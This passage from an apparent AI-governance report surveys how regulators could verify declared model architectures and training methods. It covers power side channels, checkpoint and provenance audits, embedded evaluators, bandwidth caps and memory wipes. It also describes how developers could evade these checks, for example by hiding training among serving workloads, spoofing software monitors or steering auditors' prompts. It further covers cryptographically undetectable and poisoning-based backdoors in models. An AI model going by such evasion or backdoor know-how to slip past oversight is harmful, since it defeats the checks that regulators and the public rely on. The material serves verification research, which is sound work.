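According to the building study, a developer has no reason to imitate training while trying to hide it. That is reasonable under a ban on training, but under a rule that only restricts model designs, the developer can train openly and only has to hide what kind of model it is training. If a forbidden model's training steps took about as long and used about as much power as those of the declared model, these detectors would be unlikely to flag it.

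The three studies also left out reinforcement learning, which a rule on training methods might restrict. Its power trace would probably look like that of serving while the model generates its attempts.

### Can signals identify an architecture?

Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, tried to identify transformers from an Nvidia chip's power and temperature readings. They took about seven readings a second for two minutes while each model ran. Larger models generally drew more power and heated the chip faster. A classifier trained on recordings of eight public language models picked the correct model family out of four 89 percent of the time on average. For eight vision models, the average was 84.75 percent. Accuracy on the language models was about the same when another program shared the chip.

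Within a family, the classifier always got the number of layers or attention heads right. (Attention heads are the parts of an attention operation that work side by side.) But it had very few options to choose from. One family had only two language models, one with twice as many layers as the other, and another family had four. Chaudhuri and colleagues also built nine transformers of their own. Among the four with 16 attention heads, the classifier picked the right number of layers 96.25 percent of the time.

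Memory traffic can reveal the sizes of the layers more directly. Encryption hides the numbers a chip reads, but not necessarily where they are or how many there are. A 4,096 by 16,384 matrix of two-byte numbers takes up 134 megabytes, and so does an 8,192 by 8,192 one. Someone who could also see how many numbers go in and come out could tell them apart, because the first matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384, while the second takes in 8,192 and produces the same number.

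*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of such attacks, describes one that recovered the architecture and weights of encrypted image-recognition networks from the way specialized chips accessed their memory. Another attack, Leaky DNN, recovered layer dimensions from small delays when a shared chip switched between programs. Rahman and Tajdari also cite an experiment in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cable revealed how a network's layers fit together.

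Timing can identify whole models too. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a program that shares a chip with a language model and measures delays in moving memory. Its classifier chooses among 20 known models. The researchers trained it on one cloud company's machine and tested it on another's.

Memory traffic could be particularly useful for detecting whether a model loops through the same layers. A model that runs 60 layers twice reads the same weights again, while one with 120 separate layers reads new ones. The two models should draw almost the same power. But a verifier would need detailed access to the chip's memory traffic, which a sensor on the power cable can't provide.

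These studies mostly observed models in use, not during training. Training adds the backward pass, gradient exchange and weight updates, so a verifier would need new recordings. Much of the training method may leave no recognizable trace. For example, if a permitted reward and a forbidden one take the same amount of computation, the power draw wouldn't show which one the developer used.

### A design nobody has recorded

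A classifier trained on eight models will label a ninth as whichever of the eight it most resembles. It would therefore mislabel a new architecture, which is what a regulator would most want to find, as a known one. Kimpson's approach suits this problem better because it can detect that a signal matches nothing in the reference. A regulator could record the signals of each approved design and investigate anything that looked different.

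The model's design is only one of many influences on the signal. Wang and colleagues found that batch size, passage length, number format, the way the work is split among chips and the type of chip all change the power trace. If an honest developer doubled the batch size, it might appear to have switched models, so the regulator would need recordings of every approved design in many configurations. Differences in power draw between models also shrink as a chip approaches its power limit. At the limit, a larger model mostly takes longer to run without drawing more power.

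Some important differences might barely show even in a clean recording. The chip performs almost the same operations whether a transformer writes a token after every pass or carries a hidden state forward, even though the two designs differ hugely in opaque serial depth. Nobody has tested whether power measurements could be used to distinguish them.

### From one chip to thousands

Training is easier to notice on a large cluster. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) found that the swings in power draw during fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model became more pronounced as the number of servers grew.

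The architecture, however, becomes harder to identify, because different chips may be working on different layers at the same moment and a building's meter records only their total power draw. The power supplies also blur fast changes. If a forward pass through 100 layers took one second, each layer would take 10 milliseconds, and a delay of 50 milliseconds would blend five layers together. None of the experiments on recognizing architectures was run under conditions close to these.

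Sensors at every chip would recover some of the detail. Each would produce 78 kilobytes a second, so 10,000 sensors would produce a manageable 780 megabytes a second. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If each sensor raised one every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test, the verifier would get about 1,100 an hour. The verifier could reduce these by investigating only when many sensors raise an alarm together, as they should during a large hidden run. Nobody has tried this on a cluster.

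Developers would also have good reason to object to detailed sensors. Methods exist for recovering a network's weights from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, and *Kraken* (2026) extends them to language models and to sensors farther from the chip. If rivals agreed to sensors beside every chip, they would have to keep the raw readings inside the data center and let only the detector's result leave. A slow meter on the building's power supply would expose far less, but it could detect little more than the rhythm of the training.

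## What can auditors learn from code, checkpoints and staff?

An auditor with access to the developer's files doesn't have to guess the model's design from a power trace. The source code describes the architecture and the update rule, the checkpoints contain the weights, and staff can explain the choices they made. But all of this evidence comes from the developer under suspicion, so much of an audit consists of checking whether the code, checkpoints and staff accounts agree with one another and with the model people use.

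### What the code leaves open

Training code shows the intended method, including which layers the model has, whether any of them run more than once, which optimizer updates the weights, and whether the reward program takes the chain of thought as input. But a company's code usually contains many variants, and a settings file chosen at launch determines which one runs. To find out what happened in a particular run, an auditor also needs its logs, which should record the code version, the settings, the loss at each step and the times of any restarts. The developer can edit these logs, so they are much better evidence if it published hashes of them during the run.

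A frontier developer also has more code than a few auditors could read. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research, and ranks AI-assisted code review first among those aimed at known developers. An AI would read all the production and research code, and perhaps experiment logs and documents, but report only findings relevant to the ban, such as a program that contains a novel training algorithm. Human inspectors wouldn't see the proprietary details, but they would still need some assurance that every required review takes place and that nobody can trick the AI into approving forbidden code.

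Scher would also have inspectors review the code for training on large monitored clusters. A group could develop a forbidden method in a small secret data center, but would probably want a large cluster to train a frontier model with it. The reviewers could then notice the unfamiliar method.

### What a checkpoint fixes

A checkpoint is mostly a collection of named matrices, whose sizes reveal details of the model's architecture. An auditor could inspect OPEN-1B's checkpoint to find the number of layers, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and the number of possible tokens. If someone claimed different values, the auditor would discover the mismatch when loading the file.

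Other parts of the architecture don't affect the sizes of the weight matrices. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix in an attention layer could serve 16 heads of 128 numbers each or 32 heads of 64. Running the same layers repeatedly in a loop doesn't change the sizes either. To find the number of heads or loops, the auditor would have to run the model with different values and see which version predicts text well.

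Auditors can learn little from the checkpoint about how the model was trained. Reinforcement learning doesn't change the names or sizes of the weight matrices. If the developer saved the file so that training could be resumed, it also includes the optimizer's running averages. Auditors can rule out some update rules by checking whether there are one or two averages per weight, but nothing in the file identifies the reward.

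### Checking the files against each other

An auditor with the code, the logs, several checkpoints and its own machine could proceed roughly like this:

1. Build an empty model from the declared code and settings, and compare the name and size of every matrix with the final checkpoint. Nothing should be missing or left over.
2. Load the checkpoint, run the model on new prompts and record the probability of each token.
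3. Send the same prompts to the deployed model. The probabilities should match exactly if the developer uses repeatable arithmetic, and otherwise to within rounding.
4. Load a series of earlier checkpoints and measure their losses on the same text. The losses should follow the curve in the log.
5. Check whether the weights moved by a plausible amount between checkpoints, given the logged number of steps and the learning rate.

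The last step needs no retraining. A common type of optimizer divides one running average by the square root of the other, which limits how far it can move a weight. With typical settings for language models, that limit is only slightly more than the learning rate per step, so over k steps

$$|\theta_{t+k}-\theta_t|\lesssim\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta_{t+j}$$

for every individual weight, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0003, 100 steps can move a weight by about 0.03. If some weights moved by 0.2, the logged steps can't account for it. The check would miss extra training that moved the weights by a normal amount, so rerunning the interval is much stronger evidence.

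A developer that recognized the auditor's prompts could defeat the comparison with the deployed model by sending those prompts to the declared model and everyone else's to another one. To guard against this, the auditor could use ordinary customer accounts, or regenerate a random sample of answers that users had already received. Neither method would cover a model that the developer only uses internally.

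An audit like this would give good evidence of one model's architecture and weaker evidence of its training method. It would give no evidence about the other models that generated the model's training data or the runs the developer discarded.

### Testing where the weights came from

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to detect when a developer who claims to have trained a model from scratch started from an existing one. The method compares the two models' weights. A transformer layer contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order, and shuffling them doesn't change what the model computes as long as their connections are rearranged to match. Two models trained from separate random starts should therefore not share an order, but in a model fine-tuned from another, unit 17 still resembles unit 17 of the original.

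The test pairs each unit i in one model with a similar unit π(i) in the other, then calculates how well the two orders agree:

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here h is the number of units. Identical orders give r = 1, and unrelated models give a value near zero. With 10,000 units, r would rarely exceed 0.03 by chance. The test calculates a p-value for each layer, which is the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well, and then combines the p-values from all the layers.

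Zhu and colleagues compared the 210 possible pairs among 21 open models with the same architecture. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which a model had trained on 750 billion further tokens after splitting from the original. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2.

A developer could defeat this version by shuffling the units after training, so Zhu and colleagues designed another test. It pairs the units twice, using two matrices that a developer would have to shuffle in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. It also works between different architectures. For example, it identified which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model Meta had used as the starting point for a 3-billion-weight one. The test still found the connection when the researchers retrained individual layers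 from scratch to disguise a model's origin. But it doesn't give exact p-values, and nobody can list all the disguises a developer might try.

The main limitation for a regulator is that the auditor needs the weights of the suspected ancestor model. Like training records, the tests don't detect imitation, because they classify a model as independent if it learned only from another model's outputs.

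### Testing the order of the data

The memorization that Choi and colleagues test for fades but leaves a trace, so a finished model still predicts later training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether a model came from a particular training run. They take passages x whose positions t in the training order they know, and calculate

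$$\phi=\rho\big(\log\mu(x)-\log\mu_0(x),\;t\big)$$

where μ is the probability that the model under test gives the passage, μ₀ is the probability from an unrelated model, and ρ measures how well the two rankings agree. Subtracting the unrelated model's result corrects for some passages being easier to predict than others. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, a model from a different run should show no relationship between the two.

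The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear with enough passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues used up to a million 64-token passages to test models on the data they were trained on. Across more than 40 models fine-tuned from open ones, they got a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The test doesn't require the weights, because testers can estimate the probabilities by sending prompts to the model.

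The test also happened to reveal a false record. According to its documentation, one of the Pythia models was trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset. But its predictions followed the order of the data in the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers had been using this model to study how training works.

An auditor could test a declared data order in the same way, including the order within a single phase of training. Developers may not want to hand over all their data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest testing only a part they are willing to disclose, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A match would show that the model trained on those articles in that order, but it would not verify the other data, the architecture or the reward.

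### What an interface gives away

An auditor can learn something about a model's architecture from its outputs, even without the developer's cooperation. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for each possible next token. Researchers call d the hidden dimension. There may be more than 100,000 scores, but they all depend on those d numbers. So if the auditor puts the scores for more than d prompts in a table, with one row per prompt, the largest set of rows in which none is a weighted sum of the others will have d rows. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this method to find hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048 for two OpenAI models, for under $20.

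Most providers have since restricted the features this method relied on. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the probability of each token the model writes. The researchers use strange prompts, after which many tokens are about equally likely, and repeat them until enough tokens have each appeared after every prompt to fill in the table. They then estimate the number of layers and weights from how long the model takes to start answering.

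On 32 open models, the method's estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23 percent on average. For models with more than 3 billion weights, its estimates of depth and size were off by as much as 53 percent on average, which is too imprecise to enforce a limit on depth. The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million tokens.

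*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) presents a way to estimate a model's minimum size using only the text it writes. The method tests how well the model can continue famous texts, such as classical literature and scripture, because a small model can't memorize as much. If the minimum were well above the declared size, an auditor would have grounds for an investigation. Scher similarly suggests testing for capabilities that a model's declared inputs can't explain, but warns that nobody can predict capabilities well enough for such a test to prove a violation.

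### Backdoors that no audit can find

Some hidden properties escape even an auditor with unlimited access to the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D has practically the same chance of flagging the backdoored model h̃ as an honest one h:

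$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|\approx 0$$

They prove two results of this kind, under standard cryptographic assumptions. One applies to any model. To plant the backdoor, the company adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it does. Without the signing key, an auditor who can only query the model can't find even one input on which it behaves differently from the original, but an auditor who reads the code or weights might notice the extra component.

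The other result covers an auditor who has the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and cheats only by choosing supposedly random numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result for two simple kinds of model, one with random features and one with a single hidden layer.

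The paper has limited consequences for audits of ordinary language models. No amount of questioning can prove that a model has no backdoor. Inspecting the weights can't prove it for the two simple kinds of model either, but the paper doesn't extend that result to transformers. Neither proof prevents an auditor from confirming the architecture or the training method. In the case with the tampered random numbers, both are exactly as declared, so the model would correctly pass an audit of its design, but passing wouldn't show that it is safe.

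*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to some networks with many layers. Its backdoor stays hidden, apart from a small margin of error, even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. But the first layer has to consist of random numbers that never change during training, whereas developers normally train every layer of a transformer. Bogdanov and colleagues also found that one of the 2022 backdoors gave its owner no real advantage, because people without the key could fool the model at least as effectively. A 2024 construction covers some language models, but they consider it far from practical, and even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits.

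Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or that the developer could prove it drew them correctly. Shavit proposes starting every run from a known generator and a short seed, which would do much the same, especially if the verifier chose the seed.

A developer who follows the agreed method with honest random numbers could still plant a backdoor through the data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such a backdoor can't have cryptographic protection if it enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. An auditor with as many of these examples could repeat the training and learn to recognize the trigger, as the model did. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, simple triggers worked and were easy to reconstruct, while a trigger based on a hard cryptographic problem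 couldn't be reconstructed but never worked. The auditor needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, however, and might have none.

### What only people know

Staff can often tell a verifier a lot that the files may not show, such as why someone changed a reward, which older model wrote the practice problems, or whether a second team was training something similar elsewhere. The Redwood Research proposal for reporting depth, for example, relies on interviews to catch false figures.

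Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. Several of the mechanisms in the catalogue have precedents:

| Mechanism | Existing model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards | The US securities regulator pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, over $2 billion since 2010 | Someone has to know about the violation and dare to report it |
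| Interviews | Inspectors may question staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention | A government could coach its staff |
| Search warrants | The same treaty allows short-notice inspections of any facility, though no state has used this right | Inspectors need to know where to look |
| Signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions | US executives have to certify their companies' financial reports | Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent cheat |
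| Records disclosed on request | States declare relevant chemical activities and open facility records to inspectors | Weaker evidence than a resident auditor provides |

Warrants could work fairly well for verifying training methods, because researchers tend to write down their ideas and results. Scher suggests that warrants require approval from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. The catalogue warns that governments could misuse the more intrusive mechanisms for political repression.

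The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. If 50 people knew about a forbidden phase of training and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64 percent, compared with 10 percent if five people knew. Real employees don't decide independently, since they share fears and loyalties. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of the research, which would leave fewer people with anything to report.

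Staff can't report what they haven't noticed, either, such as the accidental training on chains of thought at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The evaluators already inside

Some AI companies have begun to let outsiders work in their offices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, according to the nonprofit's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

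In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

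Those redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. The evidence needed to enforce a rule on designs would probably also be useful to competitors, and Anthropic lists training information among the things it can't share publicly. A regulator might have to accept an evaluator's word that a design complies, or see the unredacted report in confidence.

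OpenAI followed in November with assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and provides for discussions with employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

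None of these arrangements includes a check of whether a model's design is permitted or accurately declared. Apollo Research comes closest by asking whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their controls. Its team has to examine the training to answer that, but it judges the method's effects, not whether the method complies with a rule. Still, evaluators with this much access could probably carry out much of the audit described above if they had a rule to check against. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders must be present during development because tests of the final checkpoint come too late to catch some problems. That argument applies even more strongly to training methods, because the final checkpoint reveals so little about them.

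In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire theirs by the end of the month. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but says the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. If the pilot fulfills the accord without examining designs, the accord probably won't require other companies' auditors to examine them either.

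### What European regulators can demand

The European Union has stronger powers because it doesn't need an invitation. Its 2024 AI Act generally requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of weights, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimizes for, the data and the computing power. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request.

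The European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, if the company's documents aren't enough to assess compliance or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It can also fine a company that supplies false information or refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

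These powers could support an audit that compares the code with the checkpoint and the deployed model. But the law doesn't ban any architecture or require anyone to confirm that a company's description is accurate. A false description could go undetected until something else, perhaps a whistleblower or an odd test result, gave the AI Office a reason to investigate.

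## How can a verifier rule out undeclared training?

An auditor could confirm every detail of a declared training run and still miss an undeclared model. The developer might have trained another model on chips it never reported, or on chips that were supposedly serving users. A forbidden model might have written the training data for the permitted one. Or the developer might deploy a different model the day after the auditor leaves. The declared record would be true in all these cases, so rerunning its steps or proving them cryptographically would not reveal the problem.

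### A permitted model with a forbidden teacher

Developers routinely train one model on text written by another. Suppose a developer commits to the hash of a file of a million worked math solutions before training begins. A verifier can use the hash to detect any later change to the file, but the hash would be the same whether students, an approved model or a forbidden model wrote the solutions.

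A regulator could ask where the text came from. If the developer says an approved model wrote a passage, the developer could commit to the model, prompt and random seed, and the verifier could regenerate a sample. Text from a forbidden model would fail this test, but the test doesn't apply if the developer passes the text off as human writing.

The student model itself may carry traces of its teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for them by comparing the student with one of its own earlier checkpoints. They collect text y from each candidate teacher k and calculate

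$$s_k=\ell_R(y_k)-\ell_S(y_k)$$

where ℓ is the average loss per token, R is the earlier checkpoint and S is the student. The teacher whose text became easiest to predict, relative to the earlier checkpoint, is the likely source. In controlled tests on 19 students, the method picked the right teacher out of four every time. Using the student's loss alone, it was right 29 percent of the time for one teacher and never for the other two.

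A regulator with a training record would have the earlier checkpoints, but it probably wouldn't have text from a secret teacher. The method can return a result of "none of the candidates", but that doesn't identify the teacher. The tests also covered only fine-tuning on a single teacher's text as the last stage of training.

Watermarks offer another way to trace a teacher. A watermarking program uses a secret key to steer the random choices among likely next words, and a model trained on such text picks up a faint trace of the key. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, ask the suspected student questions and calculate how a small, clean model's weights would have to change to make the student's answers more likely. They remove the changes that clean models' answers also produce, and check whether the remainder matches text written under the real key better than text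 written under decoy keys. If M is the number of decoys, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of decoys that match at least as well}}{M+1}$$

so 999 decoys are enough to reach 0.001. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the test detected 79 percent of the students under one watermark setting and 45 percent under another. Reinforcement learning afterward didn't remove the trace, though further fine-tuning on clean text made it harder to detect from the student's answers.

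A test for whether a model was trained on watermarked text could help a company show that a rival copied its model. Anthropic, for example, watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. But the owner of a forbidden model has no reason to watermark its text, so the test is of little use against a developer that secretly trained its own teacher model.

The verifier may therefore have to find the teacher itself. Training the teacher would take far more computing than generating the text with it. At 2,000 tokens per second, one chip could generate a billion tokens of fine-tuning data in about 139 hours, so a verifier who missed the teacher's training could easily miss the generation too.

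### Training among user requests

A data center full of chips that serve users can also train models. Neither the declared run's record nor monitoring of the building's external connections would reveal this. Cankaya and colleagues note that their gateway makes it harder to get the results of hidden workloads out but doesn't directly prevent the workloads. Power sensors beside the chips are more promising, since Gargiulo and Kulp used them to recognize training with 97 percent accuracy, but a single method with known blind spots is a weak safeguard. Several proposals therefore try to limit what hidden training could achieve.

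The simplest is the cap on data links that Scher and Thiergart suggested, which slows the exchange of gradients. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, the gradients for one step take up a terabyte. If the cap is 10 megabytes per second for each rack of chips, sending one update takes

$$\frac{10^{12}\text{ bytes}}{10^{7}\text{ bytes per second}}=100{,}000\text{ seconds}\approx 28\text{ hours}$$

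A step would normally take about 10 seconds, so this would slow training by a factor of about 10,000. Serving text to users typically needs no more than a few megabytes per second per rack.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by MIRI, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea of limiting traffic between servers, using four Nvidia A100 chips in two servers. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while serving text averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closest to causing a false alarm, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second against a proposed limit of one megabyte per second. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading approved models.

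They also tried a training method called DiLoCo, in which each server trains its own copy of the model and the copies exchange updates only occasionally, here every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still flagged the run because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

A verifier can catch a burst more easily than it can prevent the training. Under a hard cap of one megabyte per second, the 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to send. The ordinary run would have needed roughly an hour and a half to send its 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second. The cap would therefore make the run about 20 times as long, a serious delay but far less than the slowdown for ordinary training under the same cap.

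The monitor in this experiment was also software on the developer's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A real limit would need hardware the developer can't alter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left reinforcement learning and LoRA for later work, although both need much less communication than ordinary pre-training.

### Training that needs little communication

*Covenant-72B* shows how far developers can already reduce the traffic. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each participant trained its own copy for 30 steps, calculated how far the weights had moved, and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096. A change took 2 bits for its value and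 12 for its position, compared with 32 bits for every number in an uncompressed update:

$$\frac{4096\times 32}{64\times(2+12)}\approx 146$$

Little information was permanently lost, because the participants carried the unsent changes over to the next round. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, which kept the chips busy 94.5 percent of the time.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023, scored 65.6 percent after training on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues didn't train the same 72-billion-weight model in the ordinary way, so nobody knows how much the compression reduced its quality.

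With the same compression, an update for a trillion-weight model would shrink to about 27 gigabytes. The effect of a cap then depends heavily on where the regulator sets it:

| Cap per rack | Time to send a full update | Time to send a compressed update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 3.2 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 7.6 hours |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 46 minutes |
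| 125 megabytes per second | 2.2 hours | 3.6 minutes |

Thirty steps of 10 seconds take five minutes, so at 10 megabytes per second the developer would train about 10 times more slowly than without the cap, instead of 10,000 times. This estimate may be too favorable to the developer, because Covenant-72B had only 20 participants, each downloading everyone else's updates as well as sending its own, and a frontier run would need far more racks. But compression methods are still improving.

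Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines the highest cap in the table with two other restrictions. It limits each rack's memory to what the rack needs to serve the largest approved model, and a router sends every request to a randomly chosen rack. Lucid considers a developer that secretly trains a model with 60 trillion weights, about ten times the size it assumes for current frontier models. The weights and optimizer data would fill 16 to 36 racks, depending on which kinds of memory the developer used, and those racks would have to exchange intermediate results within every training step. With random routing, most of those results would arrive at the wrong rack. Lucid estimates that training would take at least 350 times as much computing.

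The estimate comes from an analysis generated by Claude, and nobody has built the system yet. The estimate also leaves out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any model small enough to train within one rack. These are large omissions for a rule on model designs. A trillion-weight model needs about 10 terabytes for its weights and optimizer averages, and Lucid's example rack has 13.5 terabytes of its fastest memory. A model with a forbidden architecture could easily be small enough to train in one rack.

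Reinforcement learning is even harder to rule out because it looks so much like serving users. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a developer could do most of the work on monitored chips and calculate the updates on a small number of hidden ones. Bandwidth limits might hardly slow this down. The essay originally concluded that existing prototypes would probably be ineffective, but its author later became more optimistic that stronger versions could be ready on short notice.

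### Wiping the memory

A rack that trains a model with little communication has to store its training progress between exchanges. A verifier could prevent this by requiring the developer to erase the rack's memory regularly and reload only approved files. If the rack's connection were capped at 10 megabytes per second, a new trillion-weight model would take more than a day to arrive uncompressed, so a daily wipe would erase it before the transfer finished. The developer would have to use updates small enough to arrive between wipes.

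The difficulty is proving that the memory is really empty. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test in which the developer fills the memory with numbers that the verifier can predict. Each number is a hash of its position and some earlier numbers:

$$L(n)=H\big(n\,\|\,L(p_1)\,\|\dots\|\,L(p_k)\big)$$

The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A machine that had kept other data there would have to recalculate the missing number. The processor in Amodo's test could calculate about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, so the designers arranged the chain to require at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate a number.

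Random questions can miss a small amount of hidden data. If a rack had 19.2 terabytes of memory and the developer used one gigabyte of it to hide data, the verifier would need to ask about 88,000 questions for a 99 percent chance of hitting that gigabyte. At a millisecond each, the questions would take about a minute and a half.

Filling the memory takes much longer. Amodo tried the method on a small computer and a server with Nvidia H200 chips, then scaled up the results to estimate that wiping a more recent Nvidia GB200 system would take about 24 hours, or about 43 minutes without the disks. The test disk had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte.

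Even the 24-hour wipe may be incomplete. Disks keep spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach, and a developer might store data there by modifying the disks' own software. One outside reading of Amodo's figures puts this spare capacity at more than 100 terabytes for a full rack. Amodo expects less than one gigabyte would have to remain unwiped if the rack ran a minimal operating system, though it hasn't yet shown this on a full system.

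Moving the disks out of the racks would avoid both problems. A 43-minute wipe once a day would then take up 3 percent of the chips' time. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that wipes would be needed every few minutes to stop a developer from uploading small parts of a model, and the current method is much too slow for that.

### Small inputs and small answers

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose checking a property that serving has and frontier training lacks. A workload is compartmentalized if the developer can divide its traffic into separate pairs of inputs and outputs, and can calculate each output from its own input and a fixed program. For every pair, the input x, the output y and the computation must stay below agreed limits:

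$$|x_i|\le a,\qquad |y_i|\le b,\qquad \text{computation}(x_i\to y_i)\le c$$

Answering a user means running a fixed program on a small input. The program includes the model's weights, which the developer commits to in advance. Even a million-token prompt takes up only about 2 megabytes, and anyone with the weights and the prompt can reproduce the answer with a modest amount of computing.

A training run doesn't fit, because to reproduce the final checkpoint of a run on a trillion tokens, the developer would have to supply a million times as much text as in that long prompt and do far more computing than any answer requires. Dividing the run into single steps, each with only a little text, wouldn't help, because every step starts from the weights and optimizer averages that the previous one produced. For a trillion-weight model, those take up about 10 terabytes, or five million times the size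 of the prompt. The developer would have to include them in the input, because they aren't in the fixed program, and that would exceed the limit.

The verifier could check for undeclared training by having the developer replay random pairs on its own machines and matching them against records from network taps, so the program and the text can stay secret. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center couldn't pass this check while doing a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to pass it.

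The method's effectiveness depends heavily on the limits and on how often the developer may replace the fixed program. A developer that could commit to new weights every few seconds could train by committing to the result of each training step. Small fine-tuning updates also deserve more scrutiny, since they may be millions of times smaller than a full set of weights. The method covers only chips that the verifier monitors and that nobody is supposed to use for training, so a cluster with permission to train would still need checks of the training itself.

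### Chips nobody reported

None of these limits affects a run on chips the verifier doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier account of the gateway, excludes undeclared computing from its scope. Power meters and training records don't cover it either, because they apply only to the declared site.

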